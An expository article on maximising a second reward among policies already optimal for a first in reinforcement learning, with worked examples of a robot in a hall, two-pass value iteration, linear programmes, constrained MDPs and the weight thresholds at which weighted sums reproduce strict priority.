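# Maximising a second reward among policies already optimal for a first: bi-level optimisation in constrained reinforcement learning

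## What does it mean to maximise one reward among policies already optimal for another?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Usually a designer specifies one reward and the agent maximises it. In some tasks, the designer specifies two rewards and does not want to trade one against the other. The agent must maximise the first, and uses the second only to choose between courses of action that are equally good by the first. Mathematicians call such a ranking lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter.

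*Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) treats two cases. In the first, the aim is to reach a target in the fewest expected steps, choosing only among strategies that have the highest possible chance of reaching it. In the second, the aim is to earn the highest average reward, choosing only among strategies that have the highest possible chance of staying safe.

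### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the current state and action, but not on anything earlier.

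A policy is a rule for acting. A stationary policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over the actions available there, regardless of what happened before. It is deterministic if, in each state, it puts all the probability on a single action.

Following a policy π produces a sequence of rewards r0, r1, r2 and so on. The discounted return is their sum with later rewards shrunk by powers of γ, and J(π) is its expected value:

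J(π) = E[ r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + … ]

Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. If no reward exceeds r_max, the return cannot exceed r_max/(1−γ). Discounting also makes early rewards worth more than late ones. As a rule of thumb, an agent effectively looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9 (Roy, 2024, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

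Two further quantities do most of the work in the theory. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s once and following the policy after that. One step of reward connects them:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[ V(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. A finite discounted MDP always has one that is deterministic, and finding it is simple once the optimal action values are known: in each state, take an action with the highest Q.

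Sometimes several actions share the highest Q. As Roy notes, the agent can then split the probability among them in any way without losing expected reward, as long as it gives none to a worse action. These ties matter much more when there is a second reward, because it can only affect the choice among tied actions.

### A robot in a hall

In a small invented example, a robot starts in hall A and has a job to finish. Each step gives two rewards, one for duty and one for the mission, and the discount factor is 0.9.

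| State | Action | Duty reward | Mission reward | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go left | 0 | 0 | B |
| A | go right | 0 | 1 | C |
| A | take a shortcut | −1 | 10 | end |
| B | finish properly | 0 | 3 | end |
| B | cut through a private room | −1 | 20 | end |
| C | finish properly | 0 | 6 | end |

There are six deterministic policies (three choices in A, two in B, one in C), but only four distinct courses of action, because the choice in B matters only if the robot goes there. Going right earns a mission reward of 1 immediately and 6 one step later, so its mission return is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The same calculation gives the other returns.

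| Course of action | Duty return | Mission return |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then finish properly | 0 | 6.4 |
| Left, then finish properly | 0 | 2.7 |
| Left, then through the private room | −0.9 | 18 |
| Shortcut | −1 | 10 |

The policy that goes right and finishes properly wherever it can has mission values V(A) = 6.4, V(B) = 3 and V(C) = 6. B has a value even though the robot never enters it under this policy. Going left in A and then following the policy has an action value of 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

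Neither reward is enough on its own. If the robot maximises only the mission reward, it goes through the private room and gets a mission return of 18. If it maximises only the duty reward, going right and going left are tied with a duty return of 0, so it may well get a mission return of 2.7 when it could have got 6.4 with the same duty return.

### The problem

Write J1 for the expected return under the first reward and J2 for the expected return under the second. The problem is:

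maximise J2(π) over all policies π that maximise J1

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem for any number of rewards by repeatedly narrowing the set of all policies. The first step keeps only the policies with the highest J1, the second keeps those among them with the highest J2, and so on down the list. The policies that remain at the end are lexicographically optimal. The paper's motivating example is Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, where some objectives are categorically more important than others.

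For the robot, duty is the first reward and the mission is the second. The best attainable duty return is 0, which rules out the shortcut and the private room. Of the two remaining courses of action, going right has a mission return of 6.4 and going left has 2.7, so the optimal choice is to go right. Randomising between them is allowed but doesn't help. A robot that tosses a coin between left and right, and always finishes properly, keeps its duty return of 0 but lowers its mission return to 4.55.

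Under strict priority, the size of the forgone mission reward is irrelevant. Going right yields 11.6 less than cutting through the private room, but it would still be the correct choice if the room's reward were a million instead of 20. It is reasonable to ask whether a robot should behave this way, but that question is about whether to pose this problem. A method that sometimes chose the private room because its reward was large would be solving a different problem.

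J1 measures the return from the starting state, so a policy that goes right in A but would cut through the private room if it were ever in B also has a duty return of 0 and counts as optimal. A stricter definition requires the best duty value in every state, including those the robot never reaches, and so excludes that policy. Both definitions give the robot the same mission return from A. The stricter one is safer, since real robots do end up in rooms that they would never reach according to the model, and it also makes it possible to compute the solution state by state.

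### Weighted sums and thresholds

Two other problems look so much like this one that people often confuse them with it.

A weighted sum combines the two rewards into a single objective, J2 + w·J1, for some positive weight w. With w = 1, the private room scores 18 − 0.9 = 17.1 and beats going right, which scores 6.4. With w = 10, the private room scores 9 and still wins. A large enough weight reverses the choice in this example, but whether the robot respects its duty still depends on how the weight compares with the mission rewards available, whereas under strict priority no mission reward can make up for a breach of duty.

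The second related problem is the constrained Markov decision process. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) describes this as optimising one expected discounted total while keeping others within bounds specified in advance. If the designer requires a duty return of at least −0.45, the best policy is for the robot to go right or left with equal probability in A and always cut through the private room in B. Its duty return is half of 0 plus half of −0.9, which is −0.45, and its mission return is half of 6.4 plus half of 18, which is 12.2.

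This shape is typical. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), drawing on Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs, gives the general result that, with one constraint, the optimal policy randomises between two deterministic policies and needs to do so in at most one state, which here is A. Without the constraint, a deterministic policy is enough. The same is true of maximising a weighted sum of the rewards, which is an ordinary single-reward problem. But *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) stresses that when the rewards are kept separate, randomisation can reach pairs of returns that no deterministic policy attains, and in this example (−0.45, 12.2) is such a pair.

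The randomised policy that earns 12.2 meets the constraint only on average. In any single run, the robot is equally likely to fulfil its duty completely or to walk straight through the private room. An average is often what the designer cares about for a budget of fuel or money, but it seems an odd requirement for a duty, and it is unlikely to satisfy the room's occupant. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, raises a related worry about randomised policies in healthcare, where somebody would have to explain to practitioners why a random number generator helped pick the treatment. If the designer rules out randomisation, only the two courses with a duty return of 0 meet the threshold of −0.45, and the constrained answer falls back to 6.4.

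The constrained and lexicographic problems can therefore agree, and they also agree, with or without randomisation, when the designer sets the threshold at exactly 0. Any lexicographic problem with two rewards is a constrained problem whose threshold is the highest attainable J1. Skalse and colleagues nevertheless call the two "qualitatively different", because the designer of a constrained problem sets the threshold beforehand, while in a lexicographic problem it results from the first maximisation. The designer of a lexicographic problem therefore does not need to know what level of safety the environment permits.

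Suppose every proper finish, in B or in C, now reduces the duty reward by 0.1, perhaps because the robot cannot help making some noise. The best attainable duty return drops to −0.09, so a designer who had fixed the threshold at 0 now has a problem with no solution. The strict ranking still works, because right and left remain tied for the best duty return, the other two courses remain far worse, and the robot goes right for its mission return of 6.4. A threshold set too low can always be met, but the agent uses whatever slack it leaves to increase the mission return, as it did to reach 12.2.

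### Two levels and one decision-maker

An optimisation problem is bi-level when its feasible set is the solution set of another optimisation problem. In the robot's case, the lower problem is to maximise J1, and the upper problem is to maximise J2 among the policies that solve the lower problem. The names can be slightly confusing because the lower problem has the higher priority.

Dempe, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Bilevel Programming and Extensions*, use the name "simple bilevel" for the problem of minimising a function f over the set of points that minimise another function h. In one of their examples, many vectors may fit a system of linear equations equally well, and the upper problem picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, a standard way to find a solution with few non-zero entries. Replacing the vector with a policy, h with −J1 and f with −J2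 gives the lexicographic problem. The problem is "simple" because it has only one decision variable, whereas the usual bi-level problem has one for each level.

The simple problem also has a practical advantage. Dempe and colleagues observe that it is convex if f and h are convex, which is not true in general of the usual two-variable problem. Expected return is not a convex function of a policy's parameters, but the observation applies to reinforcement learning if we describe a policy by how often (with discounting) it visits each state-action pair, instead of by its action probabilities. Both returns are linear in these frequencies, and for a finite MDP the attainable frequencies form a convex set, so both levels are linear in this description.

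Papers on "bilevel reinforcement learning" tend to study the two-variable kind of problem. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, describe it in terms of a leader and a follower. The leader chooses a variable x, which determines the rewards and possibly the transition probabilities of the follower's MDP. The follower then finds an optimal policy for that MDP, and the leader's objective depends on both x and the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the leader designs a reward, and the follower's optimal policy for that reward should be the behaviour people wanted. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, let the leader's variable change both the reward and the constraint of the follower's problem.

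In the lexicographic problem, the upper level cannot change the lower level's reward. A strict ranking protects the first reward only if whoever pursues the second cannot change the first. Suppose a building manager cared only about the mission and could edit the duty rewards. The manager would set the penalty for the private room to 0, the private room would join the candidates, and the robot would collect 18 while remaining formally optimal for duty.

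Still, the two kinds of problem overlap when the follower has several optimal policies. The leader's problem is then ambiguous because it doesn't specify which of them the follower will use. *A Review on Bilevel Optimization* (2017) puts quotation marks around the upper-level minimisation for this reason. The usual remedy is the optimistic convention, which *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) defines as selecting the lower-level optimum that is best for the upper-level objective. Shen and colleagues adopt this convention by minimising over the leader's variable and the follower's policy together. The pessimistic convention instead assumes that the follower uses the tied policy that is worst for the leader. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) finds this harder to handle because it turns a maximisation over the tied policies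 into a max-min problem.

Optimising the leader's payoff can lead to such a tie. In a game from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the leader commits to playing an action with probability p. The follower's best reply gives the leader 3 + p when p is below 1/2 but only 1 + p when it is above, so the leader wants p as close to 1/2 as possible from below. At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5, its optimum, under the optimistic convention but 1.5 under the pessimistic one.

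If the leader's variable is removed or fixed at a single value, the leader can only choose among the follower's optimal policies. With optimistic tie-breaking, this is the lexicographic problem again. With the duty rewards fixed, the robot's mission gets 6.4 under the optimistic convention and 2.7 under the pessimistic one. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) uses the same formula within a larger game, where the reward of a complete leader policy is the leader's highest return among the outcomes that maximise the follower's return.

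In a game, optimism is the assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which is sometimes doubtful because the follower is someone else and has no reason to do so. In the robot's problem, one decision-maker holds both rewards, so choosing the best of the tied policies is what the problem requires. Some methods from the leader-and-follower literature therefore do not carry over. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, use a map that selects one of the lower-level optima, and Saxena and Aggarwal evaluate the upper objective at whatever policy a fixed training algorithm returns. Both approaches are reasonable for tuning x, but the lexicographic problem is to decide which of the optima to select.

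### The mission comes second

The numbering of the two rewards needs some care in the case that Makarova and Abbas (2025) study in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. "Deontic" means relating to duty. Their example is a home-care robot that reminds an elderly person to take medication, helps her in and out of the shower and makes a simple breakfast. The designer's reward is higher when the robot finishes these tasks faster, but the quickest order may clash with what people expect. On most days breakfast follows the shower, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over her coffee.

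Makarova and Abbas distinguish an explicit reward R for the mission from an implicit, deontic reward R_d, whose optimal policies are supposed to be the ones that meet the robot's obligations. Finding the best policy that respects the obligations then means maximising the return under R among policies that maximise the return under R_d. Here R_d is the first reward and R is the second.

The duties take priority over the mission. Readers can easily mistake the mission for the main objective, and the duties for a restriction added afterwards, because the mission is the reason for building the robot and its reward is the only one anybody has written down. In the tables for hall A, the designer of a real robot would have the mission column but not the duty column, which is applied first.

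## How is the problem solved when both rewards are known?

Suppose for now that the designer has both columns of the table for hall A. With six policies, the designer can list them all and compare their returns. But a problem with 50 states and four actions in each has about 10³⁰ deterministic policies, which is too many to list. The standard method instead solves two ordinary single-reward problems, one after the other. It works because only certain sets of policies can be optimal for a reward.

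### Optimal policies form a product set

In an appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) state that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if it can be defined by listing the allowed actions in each state. Each state s has a non-empty list o(s), and the set contains exactly the policies that use only actions from o(s) in every state s. "Reward" here means a single number that depends only on the current step, and "optimal" must mean optimal in every state.

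The set of optimal policies is a product set, because any allowed choice in one state can be combined with any allowed choice in another. If one optimal policy goes left in state 1 and another goes right in state 2, then the policy that does both is optimal too.

One half of the proof uses a reward defined from the lists, where R(s, a) is 0 if a is in o(s) and −1 otherwise. A policy that takes only listed actions has value 0 in every state, which is the maximum because no reward is positive. A policy that sometimes takes an unlisted action in some state has a negative value in that state. The optimal policies are therefore exactly those that take only listed actions.

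The other half starts from a reward and finds the lists. Skalse and Abate use the fact that all optimal policies share the same action values Q\*, and let o(s) contain the actions with the highest Q\*(s, a). Suppose that a policy π gives positive probability to a worse action in state s. Then

V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s)·Q^π(s, a) ≤ Σ π(a|s)·Q\*(s, a) < V\*(s)

and π is not optimal. Now suppose that π uses only actions in o(s). Each of these actions has the value V\*(s), so V\* satisfies

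V\*(s) = Σ π(a|s)·( R(s, a) + γ·E[ V\*(s′) ] )

in every state. The value of π satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. So the value of π is V\*, and π is optimal.

Some natural tasks fail this test, such as Skalse and Abate's example, "always go in the same direction". Always going left and always going right both carry out the task, but a policy that goes left in one place and right in another does not, so no reward makes all the correct policies optimal and no others. The same test applies to an agent's duties.

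### Two passes

The lexicographic problem can be solved using the half of the proposition that turns a reward into a list o(s) of optimal actions for each state. Deleting every action outside o(s), while leaving the transition probabilities unchanged, gives a smaller MDP. Every state keeps at least one action, and the policies of the smaller MDP are exactly the policies that are optimal for the first reward. Maximising the second reward among them is then an ordinary unconstrained problem. Deleting actions state by state works only because the actions permitted in one state don't depend on the choices made in another.

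The algorithm has four steps:

1. Solve the problem for R1. Value iteration does this by starting from any guess for V1 and repeatedly replacing V1(s) with the maximum over all actions of R1(s, a) + γ·E[V1(s′)], until the values settle.
2. In each state, keep the set o(s) of actions with the highest Q1.
3. Solve the problem for R2 in the same way, but take the maximum only over o(s).
4. In each state, choose an action in o(s) with the highest Q2.

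If there is a third reward, the agent keeps all the actions that tie in step 4 and makes another pass. Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of value iteration.

In the hall, the calculation can start from the end and work backwards. The table shows the action values from each pass.

| State | Action | Q1 (duty) | In o(s)? | Q2 (mission) |
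|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | finish properly | 0 | yes | 3 |
| B | cut through a private room | −1 | no | |
| C | finish properly | 0 | yes | 6 |
| A | go left | 0 | yes | 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |
| A | go right | 0 | yes | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 |
| A | take a shortcut | −1 | no | |

So o(A) contains left and right, o(B) contains only the proper finish, and the robot goes right for a mission return of 6.4.

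Step 3 is easy to get wrong. A programmer might solve each reward separately over all actions and apply the lists only when the robot acts. The mission value of B is then 20, because the calculation assumes the robot will cut through the private room. Both actions are in o(A), and going left appears to be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, against 6.4 for going right, so the robot goes left. But the list for B rules out the private room, so the robot finishes properly and gets 2.7, the lowest mission return of any deterministic policy that respects its duty.

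The robot's duty return is still 0, so a test that checks only for breaches of duty would miss this bug. Comparing the predicted mission return of 18 with the actual return of 2.7 reveals it. Skalse and colleagues avoid the same mistake in their learning algorithm by taking the maximum in each update only over actions not ruled out by the higher-priority rewards.

### Determinism, starting states and discount factors

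The smaller MDP is finite and discounted, so it has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. A lexicographic policy therefore always exists in this setting, and the agent can follow it without remembering past states or choosing actions at random. This policy also has the highest second value in every state among policies that are optimal for the first reward everywhere.

Skalse and Abate define optimality by J, the return from the starting distribution, so a policy has to be optimal only from where the agent starts. Under that definition, their proposition fails in the hall. "Right in A, private room in B" and "left in A, proper finish in B" both have a duty return of 0, but combining the left turn of the second with the private room of the first gives −0.9, so the optimal set is not a product set. The proposition holds for J if the agent has some chance of starting in each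 state.

The two-pass method gives the right answer even without this repair. A policy is optimal from A exactly when it takes only actions in o(s) in every state s that it can reach from A. Changing its actions in the other states to ones in o(s) makes it optimal everywhere without changing either of its returns from A. So the best second return from A is the same under both definitions.

Skalse and colleagues also allow the two rewards to have different discount factors. The first pass then uses γ1 and the second uses γ2. Nothing else changes, because the first pass still produces a list of optimal actions for each state, and a stationary policy is still enough.

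Maximising a weighted sum of the two rewards may require a non-stationary policy, according to a 2022 result by Pitis and colleagues that Skalse and Abate cite. At step t, the sum is γ1^t·r1 + w·γ2^t·r2, so the relative weight of the second reward is w·(γ2/γ1)^t, which changes over time if the discount factors γ1 and γ2 differ. An agent could therefore be right to prefer the second reward early on and the first reward later, in the same state.

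The choice of γ1 still matters because it can determine which actions tie. Suppose a robot cannot avoid a duty penalty, but can choose between a penalty of 1 now and a penalty of 1.25 one step later. The two are equal only if γ1 = 0.8, so the mission reward can affect the choice only at that value. With γ1 = 0.9 the robot must take the penalty now, and with γ1 = 0.7 it must postpone it.

### The same problem as a linear programme

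A different calculation gives the same answer and makes the geometry easier to see. It works with a policy's discounted visit frequencies x(s, a), which together are called its occupancy measure. The two returns are:

J1 = Σ R1(s, a)·x(s, a) and J2 = Σ R2(s, a)·x(s, a)

Non-negative numbers x(s, a) come from some policy exactly when visits balance in every state s′:

Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ·Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s, a)·x(s, a)

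Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ from s after action a. The first linear programme maximises J1 under these conditions to find its maximum, J1\*. The second maximises J2 under the same conditions plus the equation J1 = J1\*. In any state s the agent visits, the policy's probability for action a is x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

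*Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (2016) mentions a linear programme whose solution is the vector of optimal values. It is the dual of the single-reward programme used here, so the first pass can use either one.

The points that satisfy the balance conditions form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. For the hall, it is a tetrahedron whose four corners are the four courses of action. The duty return is 0 along the edge that joins "right, then finish properly" to "left, then finish properly", and negative everywhere else, so this edge is the face that is optimal for the first reward. The mission return is 6.4 at the "right" end of the edge and 2.7 at the "left" end, so the solution to the second programme is the corner where the robot goes right.

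This also explains why a threshold can require randomisation when a strict ranking does not. Every corner of a face is a corner of the whole polytope, so some deterministic policy is always among the best points on the face. A duty threshold of −0.45 slices through the middle of the tetrahedron and creates new corners partway along its edges. The best of these is halfway between going right and cutting through the private room, which is the randomised policy with a mission return of 12.2.

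The solution to the linear programme does not determine a policy in states that the agent never visits. When the robot goes right, x is 0 for both actions in B, so the formula for the policy there becomes 0 divided by 0. Giving every state a positive starting probability fixes this.

### When waiting is free

The proof of the proposition used discounting in one step, to ensure that an equation had a single solution. Without discounting, the lists can allow policies that are not optimal.

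Suppose a robot is one step from its target and its only aim is to reach it eventually. The robot can go now or wait. After one wait it can still reach the target with certainty, so both actions have the same value and belong on the list of allowed actions. But a robot that always waits never arrives. The optimal policies are those under which the robot eventually goes, and no list of allowed actions describes exactly that set.

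Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show that when the first objective is to reach a target, deleting the non-optimal actions keeps every optimal strategy but also keeps some that can loop forever without reaching the target. Their second pass rules these out by minimising the expected number of steps to the target, given that the agent reaches it. When the first objective is to stay safe, deletion leaves exactly the optimal strategies, because an agent can fail only by leaving the safe region at some definite step, not by delaying forever.

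The second pass can make a large practical difference. On one grid of Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses slippery ice with holes in it, the program Storm returned a strategy that had the best possible chance of reaching the target but took 345 steps on average, while other strategies with the same chance averaged only 34. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues solve both of their problems in polynomial time with two calls to existing software like Storm.

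### Bias and Blackwell optimality

Lexicographic problems also arise with a single reward, when long-run performance takes priority over early performance. The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. Its bias is the total amount by which its rewards exceed that average, counted from the starting state. A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest possible gain and, among policies with that gain, the highest bias in every state. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) explicitly treats finding such a policy as a bi-level problem.

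They illustrate it with a two-state environment from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook, in which every stationary policy has a gain of −1. The following numbers have the properties they describe. State 2 gives a reward of −1 at every step, and the agent never leaves it. In state 1, the fast action gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to state 2. The slow action gives a reward of 5 and moves the agent to state 2 with probability 1/2; otherwise the agent stays in state 1. The gain is −1 either way, since the agent always ends up in state 2. The fast action earns 11 more than that average for one step, so its bias is 11. The slow action earns 6 more per step for two steps on average, so its bias is 12 and it is bias-optimal.

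A discounted calculation gives the same answer only if the discount factor γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909. With the common choice of γ = 0.9, it selects the fast action instead. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that such thresholds are hard to estimate when the dynamics are unknown. Setting γ extremely close to 1 also fails, because the gain term becomes so large that finite numerical precision hides the other differences and the policies look equal again. Optimising gain and then bias avoids having to find a suitable γ.

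Two policies can also tie on bias. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines a sequence of further tie-breakers, each of which is the policy's bias when the reward is minus the previous bias. At each order, only policies that were optimal at all earlier orders are compared. Policies that are optimal at every order are Blackwell-optimal, and at least one always exists. This is equivalent to David Blackwell's original 1962 definition, under which a policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold up to 1. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (2017) derives two criteria in this family from assumptions about a decision-maker's preferences, which gives them a justification beyond their usefulness as tie-breakers.

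The trouble with waiting returns here, because the average reward ignores any finite delay. If the agent can wait for nothing or move to a state that pays 1 forever, one wait costs no gain, but waiting forever costs all of it. A list based only on gain would therefore keep "wait". The algorithm that Boone and Tuynman build on, Puterman's policy iteration, checks two neighbouring orders at a time and narrows the available actions as it goes. Their version returns a list of actions for each state, so that any combination of them is a valid answer. (Since they estimate the MDP from noisy data, they also have to keep actions that only nearly tie.)

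### Variance as the second objective

Other researchers have used the second objective to reduce risk. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, reports that most earlier work on minimising variance considered only policies with an optimal mean. This is a lexicographic problem with the mean first, but the second objective, variance, is not a reward. It involves the square of the mean, so we cannot calculate it by adding up a contribution from each step.

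Once the first pass has fixed the mean, we can. All the remaining policies have the same expected return V\*(s) from each state. Splitting the variance of the return into the part that the next step settles and the part that comes later gives

Var(s) = Var[ R + γ·V\*(s′) ] + γ²·E[ Var(s′) ]

This has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation, with a new cost per step and a discount factor of γ² instead of γ. Randomising among actions in o(s) adds no further term, because they all have the same expected return. For an action with a fixed reward, the cost is 0 if it always leads to a state worth 5, and 25γ² if it leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 10. The second pass minimises the total of these costs, choosing only among actions in o(s).

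Xia extends this kind of reduction to policies whose mean equals any chosen constant, not just the highest one. The result is again an unconstrained MDP with a new discounted criterion and a new reward, and a deterministic policy is again enough. The problem is harder if the mean is not fixed. Mannor (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the expected return and the expected squared return are each linear, so methods for constrained MDPs can handle the two together. He also warns that trading mean against variance sometimes leads to counterintuitive policies.

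### Mixing worst-case and summed costs

In the variance problem, the agent can choose its action from the current state alone, but this is no longer true when an objective depends on the worst moment of a journey. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev et al., 2025) studies agents that must reach a goal while minimising several costs in strict order of priority. Some costs, such as time and energy, add up along the way. For others, only the largest single cost counts, which suits a robot that one dangerous passage could cause to fail.

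Ordinary value iteration fails for a worst-case cost because the expected maximum can differ from the maximum of the expectations. If the next step costs 5 and the largest cost after it is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the expected largest cost is the average of 5 and 10, which is 7.5. Using only the expected later cost, which is 5, gives a maximum of 5 instead.

The best action can also depend on what has already happened. A robot that has made a step costing 90 can make any number of further steps costing up to 90 without increasing its worst cost. Another robot in the same place, with a worst cost of 20 so far, may do better to take a detour. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the largest cost so far, λ, to the state, and the recursion becomes

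J(s, λ) = min over a of Σ P(s′|s, a)·J(s′, max{λ, c(s, a, s′)})

where c is the cost of a step and J equals λ at the goal. The rest of the method is familiar. The algorithm solves for the first cost, keeps the best actions (or those within a small slack ε of the best), and minimises the next cost over what remains. It has to keep λ in the state even when the next cost is an ordinary sum, because the list of allowed actions depends on λ.

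Waiting at no extra cost is a problem here too. After a step with a cost of 90, the robot can wander through lower-cost cells forever without raising its worst cost, and it may do this instead of taking a higher-cost step that leads to the goal. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues set a time limit and a large penalty for missing it, so the state must also include the number of steps left. If the robot has to visit places in a particular order, the state also includes its progress through that task. Each addition multiplies the number of states the algorithm has to handle.

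The paper tests the method on a small grid where a robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The worst-case cost of a step is 20, except at two gateways, where it is 90 and 30. With a limit of 200 steps and a penalty of one million, the robot went through the gateway with a cost of 30. It did the same in a second test, which added a required order of visits and a summed cost as the second priority. The paper shows one trajectory for each test and doesn't compare the method with a planner that uses only summed costs, so the tests illustrate the method but give little evidence of how well it scales.

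The penalty also makes the priority of reaching the goal less strict than the problem requires. Since the robot can slip at any step, every policy has some chance of missing the limit. The planner trades off that chance, multiplied by a million, against the cost of the gateways. It would choose the gateway that costs 30 over the one that costs 90 even if this led to about six more failures in 100,000 journeys.

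## Can one weighted reward give the same policy?

Designers often add two rewards together instead of ranking them, and give the more important one a very large weight, for example by setting a penalty of one million for missing a time limit. Any ordinary reinforcement learning program can then maximise the sum. For the robot in the hall, weights of 1 and 10 on the duty reward were too small, and the robot still cut through the private room. But in a finite problem some weight is always large enough, and we can calculate it from the returns.

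### The threshold

With the combined reward R2 + w·R1, a policy's return is J2(π) + w·J1(π). In the hall, going right scores 6.4 whatever the weight, the private room scores 18 − 0.9w and the shortcut scores 10 − w. Going right beats the shortcut once w is above 3.6, and it beats the private room when

w > (18 − 6.4)/0.9 = 11.6/0.9 ≈ 12.9

So the robot goes right for any weight above about 12.9.

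The same argument works in general. Write J1\* for the highest first return, and J2\* for the best second return among the policies that achieve it. Consider the deterministic policies that are not optimal for R1. Let δ be the smallest amount by which any of them falls short of J1\*, and let G be the largest amount by which any of them exceeds J2\*. Then for each of these policies

J2(π) + w·J1(π) ≤ (J2\* + G) + w·(J1\* − δ)

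and the right-hand side is below J2\* + w·J1\* whenever w > G/δ. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so δ is greater than 0 and the threshold is finite. The policies that are optimal for R1 all receive the same w·J1\*, so the weighted sum ranks them by J2 alone.

Randomised policies can fall short of the best duty return by much less than δ. A robot that cuts through the private room once in a million runs loses almost no duty return. But its mission gain shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio between the two is still 11.6 to 0.9 and the threshold doesn't change.

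G/δ can be higher than necessary because the largest gain and the smallest loss may belong to different policies. Suppose the shortcut reduced the duty return by only 0.1. G/δ would then be 11.6/0.1 = 116, but the shortcut gains only 3.6, so a weight above 3.6/0.1 = 36 would be enough. The exact threshold is the largest ratio of gain to loss for any single policy.

The weight needed also depends on where the robot starts. In room B, finishing properly scores 3 and cutting through the private room scores 20 − w, so the weight must exceed 17. With w = 15, a robot that starts in A correctly goes right, but it would cut through the private room if it were ever in B. A designer who wants the right choice in every state needs a weight above the highest threshold for any starting state.

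### Where finite weights stop working

*Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (Sherali and Soyster, 1983) compares strict priorities with weights for any number of objectives. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) states Sherali and Soyster's result this way: there is a number b0 such that, for every b ≥ b0, the weights 1, b, b² and so on, from the lowest priority to the highest, make the lexicographic solution optimal. This holds in a linear problem because, as explained above, the set of possible solutions has finitely many corners, so there is a smallest gap. A finite MDP is a linear problem when we describe policies by their visit frequencies.

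The result can fail if the set of solutions has a curved edge. Suppose a robot can move at any speed v between 0 and 1, with a duty reward of −v² for the noise it makes and a mission reward of v. Under strict priority it must stand still. With a weight w on duty, the weighted reward is v − w·v², which is highest at v = 1/(2w) when w ≥ 1/2. At w = 100 the robot moves at a speed of 0.005, and no finite weight stops it completely. This is because the duty loss shrinks faster than the mission gain near v = 0, so the ratio of gain to loss has no maximum. A large enough weight makes the robot as quiet as the designer likes, which may be good enough for noise but not for a duty that allows no exceptions.

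Infinitely many states can cause the same problem, because the gaps between policies may become arbitrarily small. The two rewards also need the same discount factor, because otherwise their relative weight changes over time.

### Picking the best policy without ranking the rest

Skalse and Abate prove a theorem that seems to rule out using a single reward. If a reward that depends only on the current state and action ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards also gives that order. As a corollary, no such reward reproduces the lexicographic order, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that rank all policies identically.

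No single reward gives the same order as strict priority over all policies in the hall example. Suppose the robot goes right with probability 1 − p, and otherwise goes left and cuts through the private room. For any p above 0, strict priority ranks this policy below always going left and finishing properly, because its duty return is lower. A single reward that matches this ranking must also give the policy a lower return for every p above 0. As p shrinks to 0, that return approaches the return from always going right. Always going right therefore cannot have a higher return than always going left and finishing properly, although strict priority ranks it higher.

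For example, with w = 100 and p = 0.04, going right still scores highest, at 6.4, but the randomised policy scores 3.26 and going left scores 2.7, which is the wrong order for those two. A higher weight limits such mistakes to smaller values of p but never removes them.

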